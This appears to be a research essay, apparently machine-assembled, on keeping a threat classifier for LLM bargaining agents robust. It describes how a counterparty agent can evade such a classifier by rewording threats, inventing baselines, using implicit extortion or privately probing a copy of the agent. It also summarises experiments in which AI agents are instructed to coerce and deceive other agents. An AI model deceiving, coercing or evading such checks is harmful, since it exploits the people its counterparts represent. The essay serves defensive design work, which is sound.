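# Keeping a threat classifier robust against strategic counterparties

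## What a threat classifier decides and how an opponent searches it

AI agents built on language models increasingly deal with one another, and some bargain on behalf of a person or a company. Some of the proposals such an agent receives will be coercive. A threat classifier is a trained or prompted component that labels each incoming proposal as a threat or an offer. The agent refuses threats and weighs offers on their merits. The agent on the other side, the counterparty, can therefore gain from finding an evading proposal, which is a coercive proposal that the classifier labels as an offer. A capable counterparty can search for one, and the classifier's robustness depends on how much effort that search takes and how often it succeeds.

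No published experiment seems to have tested a threat classifier against an adaptive opponent, one that learns the defence and changes its attempts accordingly. The nearest evidence comes from other classifiers, such as spam filters, credit scores and chatbot filters. How well that evidence applies to threat classifiers depends partly on what counts as a threat, which is harder to define than what counts as spam.

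### Threats, offers and warnings

Modern discussion of coercion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his analysis as six conditions: (1) the coercer aims to keep the target from some action; (2) the coercer communicates a claim; (3) the claim indicates that, if the target acts, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes acting less attractive than refraining; (4) the target finds the claim credible; (5) the target refrains; and (6) the target refrains partly to avoid the consequence. A classifier works before the target has replied, so only the first four conditions can affect its verdict.

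Threats and offers have the same form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure. We can tell them apart by comparing the outcome the target likes less with a baseline, which is what would happen, or what the target is entitled to expect, if nobody made a proposal. Someone who keeps her wallet normally goes home unhurt, so the robber's alternative is worse than the baseline and he is threatening her. Someone who declines to buy a holiday normally gets no holiday, so the travel agent is making an offer. A threat is therefore a proposal to make the target worse off than the baseline unless it complies, and an offer is a proposal to make it better off than the baseline if it agrees.

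Suppose a supplier's agent sells parts to a buyer's agent under a contract that fixes the price and weekly deliveries until December. If in June it asks for a surcharge and says deliveries will otherwise run three weeks late, it is making a threat. If it asks for the same surcharge in return for two-day delivery, which it has never provided, it is making an offer. Philosophers also discuss "throffers", which promise something better than the baseline for agreeing and something worse than the baseline for refusing, such as a discount for an exclusive contract and late deliveries without one. On the test above these count as threats, however good the promised benefit is.

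Warnings also mention bad consequences, but the speaker does not choose those consequences to make refusal worse. The lecture notes *Coercion* (2026) work through Nozick's example of an employer who announces, before a union vote, that he will close the business if the union wins. If he would rather stay open, or does not care either way, and commits to closing to deter the vote, he is threatening. If he would prefer to close and says so only to inform the workers, he is warning. The case is harder if he really would close but says so to sway the vote. Nozick leans towards calling this a warning, since the employer would close anyway and only makes the announcement to influence voters. The employer could use the same sentence in every case, so a classifier given only that sentence cannot tell the cases apart.

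American labour law has had to draw this line. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969) the US Supreme Court considered, among other cases, a Massachusetts company whose president had told his employees that the firm was on "thin ice" and that a strike could close the plant. A company pamphlet carried a cartoon of the firm's own grave, and the union lost the vote 7 to 6. The Court held that an employer may predict the effects of a union if the prediction rests on objective fact and concerns consequences beyond his control. He may also announce a decision already made to close the plant. Any implication that he might act on his own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity, makes the statement a threat of retaliation. The Court treated the president's message as a threat, partly because the company admitted at the hearing that it had no basis for blaming unions for other local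 closures.

That test is usable, but it relies on evidence from outside the message, and a classifier in the middle of a negotiation may have no hearing to supply it. The company also complained that the line was too vague. The Court answered that an employer can easily make his views known without coming close to the line, but an adaptive opponent comes close to it on purpose.

### Expected or owed

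Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which conflates what usually happens with what ought to happen. The two differ in his own example, where a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer relative to what the slave can predict, but a threat relative to what anyone owes him. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave presumably prefers the one in which he is not beaten.

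Nozick did not use the same baseline in every case, though. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* points out that the usual course of events takes precedence in another of his cases, where a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. The lecture notes on Nozick call it odd to treat this as a threat, and compare it with a shop that has sold bread at 10 lira for a year and then raises the price sharply. The shop's offer may be bad or unfair, but it is still an offer. Harry Frankfurt's alternative, set out in the companion notes *Coercion* (2026), is to compare the proposal with a world in which the proposer never intervened. By that comparison, a merchant who raises prices makes a poorer offer. Withholding something becomes a threat only if the target cannot readily get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid serious harm, and faces an unfair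 price for it.

In the most influential later account, Alan Wertheimer's, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than it ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate its rights. This handles the slave case well but has more trouble with legitimate force. Kiener, in *Coercion*, his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the critics' example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot"; the officer may be in the right and still seems to be coercing someone. David Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), objects to building morality into the definition at all. If an employer offers a pittance to a destitute islander while preventing anyone from building boats, he would compare the offer with the islander's position without that interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the coercion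 lies in stopping the boats and that the dispute is partly verbal. The dispute is more substantive for a classifier, because the job offer contains no sign that the employer is preventing anyone from building boats.

Someone building a classifier has to choose between the expected and owed baselines, and a counterparty can exploit either. Suppose the supplier has rushed urgent orders for free for two years, though the contract never mentions it, and now wants a fee. That is a threat relative to the expected baseline but an offer relative to the owed one. The expected baseline also rewards bad behaviour, since a supplier that has delivered late for months can charge for punctuality as if it were a favour. The owed baseline avoids this but needs a contract or norm that both sides can read, and the counterparty can dispute anything the contract doesn't cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's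 *Notes to Coercion* point out that Wertheimer allows several baselines, with the choice depending on what is at issue. For a bargaining agent, the main issue is whether refusing will discourage the behaviour.

### Why refuse threats and weigh offers

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple case in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can spend $500 to destroy all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 not to. Taken alone, this has the same payoff structure as any bargain, because a deal leaves both of them better off than the worst outcome. But if Bob gives in, others have a reason to threaten him too, whereas a reputation for striking good bargains brings more trade. People have less reason to threaten a target who they know will not give in, so a policy of refusing threats can benefit the target even when each refusal, looked at alone, seems foolish.

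The policy only works if the agent can tell which proposals to refuse. If the classifier mistakes a threat for an offer (a missed threat), the buyer loses whatever the threat extracts and the supplier learns a wording that works. If it mistakes an offer for a threat (a false alarm), the buyer loses a beneficial deal. Mistaking a warning for a threat is also bad, because the port strike may be real. When threats are rare, false alarms can outnumber the threats caught. If ten proposals in a thousand are threats and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of the rest, the agent rejects about fifty legitimate proposals to stop at most ten threats.

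Refusing a threat can lead to losses even when refusal is the correct decision. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a competitor who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. If Bob refuses, she may go ahead, and both lose. Making the classifier more suspicious therefore does not necessarily make it safer. The paper's remedy is a surrogate goal, which deflects the threat onto something Bob does not really mind losing.

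### Three ways past the classifier

The obvious way for an opponent to get past a threat classifier is to reword the threat and keep the plan behind it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines threatening behaviour to include menace that names no specific harm, such as "I'd choose your next words carefully". It also lists 45 forbidden keywords, including "ultimatum" and "or else". The example contains none of them, so a keyword filter would let it through.

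Broader definitions cause false alarms, so people who label negotiations write exclusions. The labelling rules in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) exclude messages that merely sound aggressive or mention that talks may fail, unless the speaker uses the breakdown as leverage. Those in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) exclude neutral explanations of the game's rules, unless the speaker uses them coercively. These exclusions are sensible, but they also describe fairly precisely what a well-disguised threat would look like.

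A second way is to manipulate the baseline instead of the wording. The supplier's agent can misstate it by claiming that a shortage will delay everyone's deliveries in July and offering priority to customers who pay the surcharge. This is an offer if the shortage is real, but if the agent invented the shortage, it is the June threat again, and the classifier can't detect that from the text alone.

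Some evidence suggests that lying works better than open pressure. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate a meeting time. An agent told to negotiate fairly got its preferred slot in 2.7 per cent of runs. An agent told to coerce got it in 53.5 per cent, but 44.7 per cent of all coercion runs ended with no deal (an upper bound, because these runs had a lower cap on turns). An agent told to deceive got its slot in 69.7 per cent of runs, and 13.4 per cent ended with no deal. In the study's other tests, the target was a reviewer. When it rejected a request that came with an overt threat, it usually named the threat and set it aside. False claims influenced it more. None of these targets had a threat classifier, and the lies were not specifically about baselines, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But it fits the worry that a target can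 be good at resisting threats it recognises and poor at checking the facts that make something a threat.

The counterparty can also actually change the expected baseline. Suppose it delivers late all spring without asking for anything, then in June offers to deliver on time for a fee. Measured against the expected baseline, this is now an offer, because late delivery has become normal. The proposal has the same structure as the slave owner's, and recognizing it as a threat requires either the owed baseline or a record of who made things worse.

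The third way, implicit extortion, involves no threatening proposal. Deliveries run late whenever the buyer's agent declines a price rise and recover when it accepts one, but nobody states the connection. A buyer's agent that learns from results will therefore refuse less often. Nozick's second condition is not met because the supplier's agent has communicated no claim, so a classifier that reads proposals cannot detect the extortion.

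Punishing a buyer's agent for refusing price rises can also be cheap for the supplier, because the agent refuses less often as it learns. Suppose each accepted price rise is worth 10 to the supplier and costs the buyer 10, while each bout of late deliveries used as punishment costs the supplier 30 and the buyer 15. If the agent still refuses half the time, the supplier loses 10 a round on average (5 in gains minus 15 in punishments). Once the agent refuses only one time in ten, the supplier makes 6 a round (9 minus 3). To detect this, the buyer would have to look at patterns of events over months and distinguish deliberate delay from ordinary bad luck, which is hard for people as well.

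### Disguise and real change

A proposal that gets through after a few failed attempts may be a legitimate offer. Suppose the buyer's agent refuses the June threat, and the supplier's agent drops the late deliveries and instead proposes two-day delivery for a fee. The classifier correctly labels this an offer. The supplier's search has led it from coercion to trade, which is the classifier's purpose.

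Disguising a threat changes its label but leaves the buyer just as badly off if it refuses. The classifier should therefore check what happens to the buyer after a refusal, measured against a baseline the counterparty has not tampered with. In testing, someone who knows the facts must separate the disguised threats from the real offers before the share of revised proposals that pass can be treated as a failure rate. Some revisions fall in between, as when a supplier cuts its threatened delay from three weeks to two days, which is still a threat but does much less harm.

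### What the search costs

Suppose each attempt costs the opponent *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of earlier attempts. The opponent spends *c* and, with probability 1 − *p*, is back where it started, so the expected cost *E* of searching until an attempt succeeds satisfies *E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = *c*/*p*. Searching is worthwhile when *c*/*p* is less than *V*, the amount a successful threat earns beyond the best honest offer.

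Suppose a success is worth *V* = 100 to the supplier's agent and each attempt costs *c* = 1. The agent breaks even when the chance of success per attempt is *p* = 0.01. If one attempt in fifty succeeds (*p* = 0.02), the search costs 50 on average and is worth doing. If one in two hundred succeeds (*p* = 0.005), it costs 200 on average and is not worth doing against a single buyer. But if ten buyers run the same classifier and the same wording fools them all, success is worth 1,000 and the search is worth doing again. Wide use of a classifier may therefore remove the protection it would give a single buyer.

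Now suppose the buyer's agent punishes each attempt it detects, say by moving some orders elsewhere, which costs the supplier *F*. On average, (1 − *p*)/*p* attempts fail before one succeeds. If the classifier catches all the failed attempts, the supplier's expected cost becomes *c*/*p* + *F*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Success chance *p* | Penalty *F* | Buyers | Expected cost | Prize | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
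| 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 148 | 100 | −48 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 10 | 598 | 1,000 | 402 |

At *p* = 0.02, a penalty of 2 makes a profitable search unprofitable, which is about the same effect as making the classifier three times harder to fool. But detection has to be good. If the classifier catches only half of the failed attempts (the rest fail because the terms are poor), the expected cost is 99 and the search is barely profitable. The penalty would have to exceed 4 to make the search unprofitable for the opponent with ten buyers in view. Large penalties also fall on honest suppliers when there is a false alarm, and those suppliers may take their business elsewhere.

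The weakest assumption is that *p* stays fixed, because an opponent that learns from its failures raises *p* as it goes. If the supplier's agent learns enough from twenty verdicts to raise *p* from 0.005 to 0.05, the whole search takes about 40 verdicts instead of 200.

### What the opponent knows

With full access, the opponent has a copy of the classifier and can search in private, so each attempt takes only computation. If that lowers *c* to 0.01, a search at *p* = 0.005 costs 2 and draws no penalties, because the buyer never sees the failures.

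An opponent that sees only verdicts has to make real proposals and take the consequences. It still learns from each query, meaning an attempt that reveals something about the verdict. The buyer's agent does not have to announce its labels for this to happen, because the opponent can tell a flat refusal from a counteroffer.

An opponent with a single attempt cannot learn from failure. At *p* = 0.02, the attempt is worth 1 on average without a penalty and about −1 with a penalty of 2. But the opponent may have practised on other buyers or on a similar model of its own.

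The defences affect different parts of this sum. Secrecy keeps the opponent from having a private copy of the classifier, so it must pay for each verdict. Picking at random among several judges (language models that each give a verdict on the proposal), or asking a committee of them, makes a wording that fooled one judge less likely to get through. Escalation passes suspicious proposals to a slower or more expensive judge. Abstention lets the classifier withhold a verdict when it is unsure, and longer deliberation gives it more reasoning before it decides. In adversarial training, the classifier learns from evading proposals that friendly attackers have already found. Human review lets a person ask for evidence from outside the message, for example on whether there is a shortage in July.

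## Threat detection in two experiments with language-model agents

Two experiments from 2026 show how language models react to threats in situations that resemble bargaining. Oesterheld and colleagues built an agent with a threat detector. Smith and colleagues had agents coerce and deceive one another and recorded how the targets replied. Neither experiment included an opponent trying to evade a detector, but together they suggest where one might start.

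### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the person actually values. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Alice comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he goes ahead, nobody gets hurt. The agents in the experiment had a similar goal, which was to prevent money from being burned. They were supposed to take a competitor's threat to burn $100 of its own money as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertising against their user.

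The goal should have no effect when nobody is making a threat. Otherwise the agent might waste effort campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Baumann prefers a goal that takes effect only in response to a threat. This requires a way to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade, which he calls "quite difficult". He suggests that learning to detect threats reliably may be critical to preventing the worst outcomes from AI.

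The threatener also has to believe in the goal. Baumann points out that people choose their threats according to what they think the target cares about. If Bob thinks the platinum sphere is a ruse, he will threaten Alice's life as before. Once Alice has the goal, she has a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who hears of it can use it against her, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. AI might make it easier to convince the threatener, who could run a faithful simulation of the agent and see how it responds. But the same access would let a hostile counterparty practise against the agent's threat detector in private.

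Baumann also argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats about as profitable as they were. If it makes them less profitable, threateners may punish the target for adopting it by harming what she originally cared about. If it makes them more profitable, she will receive more of them. The goal in the experiment was therefore for the agent to respond to surrogate threats as it does to ordinary ones. For example, an agent that gives in to a quarter of threats to run negative advertisements should also give in to a quarter of the equivalent threats to burn money.

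### Detection, translation and response

The most elaborate of the methods that Oesterheld and colleagues tried has three steps:

1. **Detection.** A model reads the scenario and answers a short list of questions: whether it contains a coercive threat, whether the threat is to burn banknotes, and whether the banknotes belong to the threatener.
2. **Translation.** If all the answers are yes, a model rewrites the scenario so that the threatener spends the same amount on an ordinary threat. Everything else stays the same.
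3. **Response.** A model decides whether the user should give in to the threat in the rewritten scenario. If the detector found nothing, it gets the original text.

Each step runs in a separate context containing only the text for that step, so the model's input at the decision step doesn't mention that the threat was about burning money. If it did, the model might infer that the user had nothing to lose and give in less often. If detection and translation were perfect, the agent would have to treat both kinds of threat alike.

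The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones. One was a single prompt that explained surrogate goals and gave labelled examples. The other was fine-tuning, in which they trained GPT-3.5 further on sample responses.

The methods were tested on 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and people checked twice. In one, a restaurant owner has turned down an expensive listing in an online directory. The directory's company then threatens to spread damaging rumours about him unless he buys the listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

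For each version they drew 20 responses and measured how often the model gave in. Comparing these shares directly would exaggerate the differences. Suppose a model gives in to both the ordinary and the surrogate threat exactly half the time. Two samples of 20 will still differ by chance, and the expected squared difference is 0.25/20 + 0.25/20 = 0.025, which looks like a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of the sampling noise. If *x* and *y* are the observed shares and *n* is the number of responses in each sample, the corrected squared difference is

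(*x* − *y*)² − *x*(1 − *x*)/(*n* − 1) − *y*(1 − *y*)/(*n* − 1).

The average of this over the scenarios is an unbiased estimate of how far the two behaviours differ, though it can be slightly negative when they are nearly the same.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match between surrogate and ordinary threats. The three-step method was nearly as close, and the single prompt did much worse. The single prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, which the other two methods hardly did. With GPT-3.5, the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model so often refused to do the translation.

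The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios without threats in which money might burn. In 266 of them someone plans to burn it, and in the other 950 the cause is an accident. The three-step method changed the models' decisions least in these scenarios, by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the single prompt by a little over 5 when the model could reason first and by more than 10 when it could not. The single prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The three-step method avoids most of these side effects because the model receives the original text unchanged when the detector finds no threat. A bargaining agent could use the same arrangement to keep its threat classifier from affecting unrelated work.

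The models discussed include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all of which are far behind those of late 2026, so the exact error rates are probably out of date.

### Giving in to pointless threats

In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, a finding that may matter more for threat classifiers than the comparison of methods. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training text. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread unless he gets $100, he probably has some reason to think the other person would mind. A model trained on such stories will treat the threat as effective. The researchers had to tell the models explicitly to ignore threats that would not hurt the user, and give them examples.

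This suggests the models reacted more to the form of the message ("do this or else") than to the consequences for the user. A classifier built on a similar model might therefore wrongly flag harmless ultimatums. It might also miss a damaging threat that lacks the usual form, though the experiment did not test this.

### A threatener who wants to be detected

The three-step method's good results are little evidence of how well it would resist evasion. Nobody in the experiment rewrote a scenario to defeat the detector, and the threatener in this scheme wants the detector to work. If the detector misses a threat to burn money, the agent treats the threat as pointless and ignores it. A counterparty facing a classifier that leads to refusal wants the classifier to miss its threats.

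A threatener could benefit from one kind of cheating, which is to promise to burn money that it secretly plans to keep. This would let it threaten the agent for free. The detector checks whose money is at stake, but it can use only the text to do so.

The researchers discuss an extension that would also change the incentives. Their agent takes both kinds of threat equally seriously, so a threatener gains nothing by switching to threats to burn money. The owner could encourage the switch by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. The agent would then have to recognise ordinary threats as well, and people making them would gain by disguising them.

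The test material was also easier than a real negotiation would be. The researchers wrote subtle, obvious, calm and aggressive versions of the threats but did not use them in the results they report. All the non-threat scenarios were about burning banknotes, so the results don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag an ordinary offer, such as faster delivery for a fee, as a threat. A model had also removed any non-threat scenario that it judged to contain a threat, probably including some borderline cases.

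The instructions on when to give in also used a broad idea of a threat. Their examples include an employee who will resign and take her inside knowledge to a competitor unless she gets a reasonable raise. If employees are entitled to leave, resigning is not a threat on the owed baseline, though giving confidential information to a competitor may be. The broad idea matters little in an experiment on surrogate goals, but an employer's agent that refused all such "threats" would turn down anyone who mentioned another job while asking for a raise.

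### Reviewers who named the coercion

The threats in the experiment by Smith and colleagues were mostly open. Besides the scheduling negotiations, the study had three settings in which one agent asked another to approve something it should have rejected: a product feature that broke privacy rules, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered plan. Six models played the requester and three played the reviewer. In the coercion runs, the requester had tools to file complaints against the reviewer or put a named person's career at risk. The reviewer received an alert when the requester used them, so it had reason to take the threats seriously.

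When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time. In 77 per cent of these rejections they stated that it had no bearing on their assessment. These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure how often reviewers detected threats, because they leave out cases in which the reviewer approved the request and nobody asked the reviewers to label threats. Some may have recognised a threat without mentioning it.

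Reviewing code also differs from bargaining. A threat against a code reviewer has no bearing on whether the code is safe, and the reviewers had a written policy to disregard business pressure when rating a flaw. A buyer's agent cannot as easily disregard the consequences of refusing a proposal, because it has to weigh them when the proposal is an honest offer.

People disagreed about which messages contained threats. Smith and colleagues paid annotators to check 300 conversations from the study against the labels of a language-model judge. On whether the requester had expressed a threat, the annotators agreed with the judge 82 per cent of the time, and two people who rated the same conversation agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time. The kappa between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.39. A threat classifier trained on labels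 like these would have quite noisy training data, even before anyone tried to fool it.

### Coercion and deception compared

Across the three review settings, telling the requester to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points, while telling it to deceive raised it by 31.2 points. Part of the gap arose because some models refused to coerce. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, refused in up to 95 per cent of its coercion runs. Among only the runs in which the requester used the assigned method and followed the other rules, the effects were 15.0 points for coercion and 35.5 for deception.

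The second comparison may be biased, because runs in which a model chose to make a threat may differ in other ways from runs in which it did not. Smith and colleagues therefore calculated a third estimate from all the runs, dividing the effect of the instruction by the increase it caused in the rate of attempts. This gave 9.5 points for coercion and 41.7 for deception. Deception had more than twice the effect of coercion on all three measures.

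The threats' share of the coercion effect is harder to determine. Runs with influence continued after a rejection, whereas baseline runs ended at the first decision, so reviewers under influence had more chances to approve. Also, 42 per cent of the coercion runs contained a false claim. Nearly all of the 943 approvals that followed a threat came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the requester had also argued its case. No reviewer gave the threat as a reason in an approval message.

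The researchers suggest this may have happened because the arguments alone persuaded the reviewers, or because the arguments let them give way without appearing to back down. The comparison between models fits the first explanation better, because Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in these settings but won approval in 18 per cent of its coercion runs, the same share as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98 per cent.

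The deception results are also confounded, because the models, not the experimenters, determined which runs contained a false claim. Deception runs with a false claim ended in approval 43 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for those without one. In code review the gap nearly disappeared (48 against 44 per cent).

The scheduling negotiations are closer to the supplier's case, because each agent represented someone with interests of their own. Each side's preferred time would cost the other side an hour that was already booked, and exactly one time suited both. A coercing agent could file a bad review of the other agent's principal or report the other agent for misconduct. Deception's overall advantage over coercion, reported earlier, varied a great deal with the model on the receiving end:

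| Target model | Coercion: preferred time won | Coercion: no deal | Deception: preferred time won | Deception: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 83% | 53% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 20% | 82% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 26% | 84% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually held out against coercion, but most of the coercion runs ended with no meeting. It accepted the other side's preferred time in more than half of the deception runs. The two sets of runs are not strictly comparable, because a set-up mistake capped the coercion runs at eight messages instead of twelve, and the coercing agent was not allowed to compromise. Some of the deadlocks might have ended in a concession if the agents had kept talking.

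Smith and colleagues also scored each outcome for the agent applying the pressure, with 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad one or no meeting. Fair negotiation averaged 0.51, coercion 0.54 and deception 0.78. An agent maximizing only its own score would therefore have had little reason to threaten and a strong reason to lie.

### Lying about the baseline

If targets usually recognise open threats but often believe false claims, the easiest way to disguise a threat may be to lie about the baseline. The supplier's agent could invent a shortage instead of searching for gentler wording. If such claims usually pass, the success chance *p* is close to 1, and the expected search effort *c*/*p* is little more than the effort of one attempt.

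Existing labelling rules would probably let this through. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* tells the judge not to call a message a threat merely because it describes a "mechanism-imposed consequence", meaning one that follows from the rules of the game. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* exempts neutral explanations, which has much the same effect. Smith and colleagues told their annotators to exclude "a real outside consequence", such as a software release that will leave on Friday whatever the reviewer decides. These exemptions make sense when the consequence is real, but the conversation alone does not show whether it is.

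A text-only classifier cannot tell true shortage messages from invented ones with the same wording. Suppose a share *t* of such messages to a buyer are true and the rest are invented. If the classifier labels them all as offers, it misses every invented one and has an error rate of 1 − *t*, whereas labelling them all as threats gives an error rate of *t*. When 80 per cent of the claims are true, the classifier makes the fewest errors by passing them all, including every lie. Adversarial training on more examples of wording cannot remove this error, because the classifier needs evidence about the shortage itself.

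Access to evidence may not be enough to protect reviewers either. The privacy reviewers in the study had both the policy and a description of the product feature, yet telling the requester to deceive still raised approval by 37 points. The increase was only 14 points among the methodology reviewers, who could check the report against the registered plan. The study does not establish why the two settings differed. Automated claim checking is also error-prone. The researchers audited 104 conversations and found that 23 per cent of their automated judge's false-claim flags were wrong, even though the judge had the source documents. They then corrected the data.

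The argument has a gap, though. Agents in the deception runs had no tools for coercion, so they were not lying to hide threats. We don't know whether a target that identifies an open threat would miss the same threat when the counterparty blames the consequence on someone else. A target might grow suspicious of any bad news that comes with a demand for money.

The buyer can also discover a lie about the baseline later, so lying may cost the supplier more than it seems to. Suppose a successful lie earns the supplier 100 more than its best honest offer. The buyer checks a share *r* of such claims, and a supplier caught lying gets the value of its best honest offer minus a penalty *F*. Lying is worthwhile when 100(1 − *r*) is greater than *rF*. To deter the lie, the penalty has to exceed 900 if the buyer checks one claim in ten, but only 100 if it checks half.

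Smith and colleagues cite a paper by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, *How LLMs Distinguish Threats from Offers*, as forthcoming in 2026, and describe it as a study of how agents reason about threats and offers. The paper does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

A direct test of the disguise would keep the buyer's losses the same if it refused and vary only the supplier's explanation for them. In one version, the supplier would openly threaten to delay deliveries. In a second, it would blame an invented shortage, and in a third, it would use the same words about a real shortage. A classifier with no outside information could not tell the two shortage messages apart, so the test should measure whether the classifier checks the supplier's stock records when it can, and how much access to them improves its accuracy.

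## Keeping the classifier secret: spam filters and credit scoring

Keeping a classifier secret does little to stop a supplier from inventing a shortage, because the lie may get through on the first attempt. Secrecy matters more when the supplier's agent has to search for terms or wording that will get through, because an agent that cannot see the boundary between threats and offers has to submit each version to learn how it is classified. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that policy makers sometimes keep classification rules confidential for much the same reason.

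Spam filters provide some evidence that keeping a classifier secret works. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compared spammers who can test messages on a filter with spammers who get no feedback. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), the spammers without feedback could not get a message past a naive Bayes filter by adding random or common words. A naive Bayes filter scores a message by how often each of its words has appeared in spam.

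### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long distrusted protection that relies on a secret design. In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The advice is partly practical, since a user can replace a leaked key in seconds but may need years to replace a leaked design.

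The owner of a threat classifier can keep its settings secret, but they don't work quite like the key to a cipher. An attacker can use every verdict to rule out some of the places where the boundary could be, but can't learn from a wrong guess at a good cipher's key how close the guess was. The owner also can't move the boundary at will, because it has to follow the real difference between threats and offers.

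Hardt and colleagues similarly argue in *Strategic Classification* (2015) that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because details of a scoring rule leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its results. They acknowledge that some problems may need secrecy anyway. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues give the example of SCHUFA, whose credit-scoring algorithm is secret in Germany. A campaign there asked the public to donate their data so that it could reverse-engineer the algorithm.

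### Evading a spam filter

How much protection secrecy gives depends on how many verdicts an opponent needs. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this into a mathematical problem, which they call adversarial classifier reverse engineering. A spammer starts with the message he would most like to send, which the filter blocks, and with a harmless message that it passes. He can submit any other message and see the verdict. He also has a cost function, which measures how much worse an altered message serves him than the original. In the simplest version the costs of the changes add up:

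*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*ᴬ|

Here *x*ᴬ is the ideal message, *xᵢ* is a feature of the altered message (such as whether a certain word appears), and *aᵢ* is how much the spammer minds changing that feature. The lowest-cost evading input is the message with the smallest *a*(*x*) among those that pass. For the supplier's agent, *x*ᴬ might be the June threat to deliver three weeks late. A threat to deliver two days late may pass more easily but puts less pressure on the buyer.

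The query complexity of evasion is the number of verdicts the search needs. Its most important property is how fast it grows with the number of features, *n*. With 20 features, the search takes about 400 queries if the complexity grows like *n*², but more than a million if it grows like 2ⁿ.

A spammer can get past a filter without learning all of it. Lowd and Meek show this for linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. When features are either present or absent, deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method for it is known. Yet the spammer can always find a message that passes and needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, using only polynomially many queries.

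Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes and the other was maximum entropy, which is also linear but learns its weights differently. The simulation counted one unit for each word the spammer added or disguised. He could choose from a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common words, or 1,000 random ones. They ran each combination 1,000 times.

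| Words available | Filter | Median cost | Median cost relative to the cheapest | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
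| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

Even in the worst run, the spammer made only 50 per cent more changes than the minimum. The table leaves out the runs in which the search never started (16 per cent for naive Bayes and 28 per cent for maximum entropy), though a real spammer could probably have restarted with a different pair of messages. Lowd and Meek also designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected a spammer who knew the field to need far fewer queries.

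Still, a supplier's agent that deals with one buyer couldn't realistically make 9,000 queries. At one proposal a day, that would take almost 25 years. A spammer can make that many because he can open a test account behind the same filter and send messages to himself. If the buyer's agent is a commercial product, the supplier may be able to do the same by subscribing and bargaining with its own copy of the agent.

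### Finding a cut-off in seven answers

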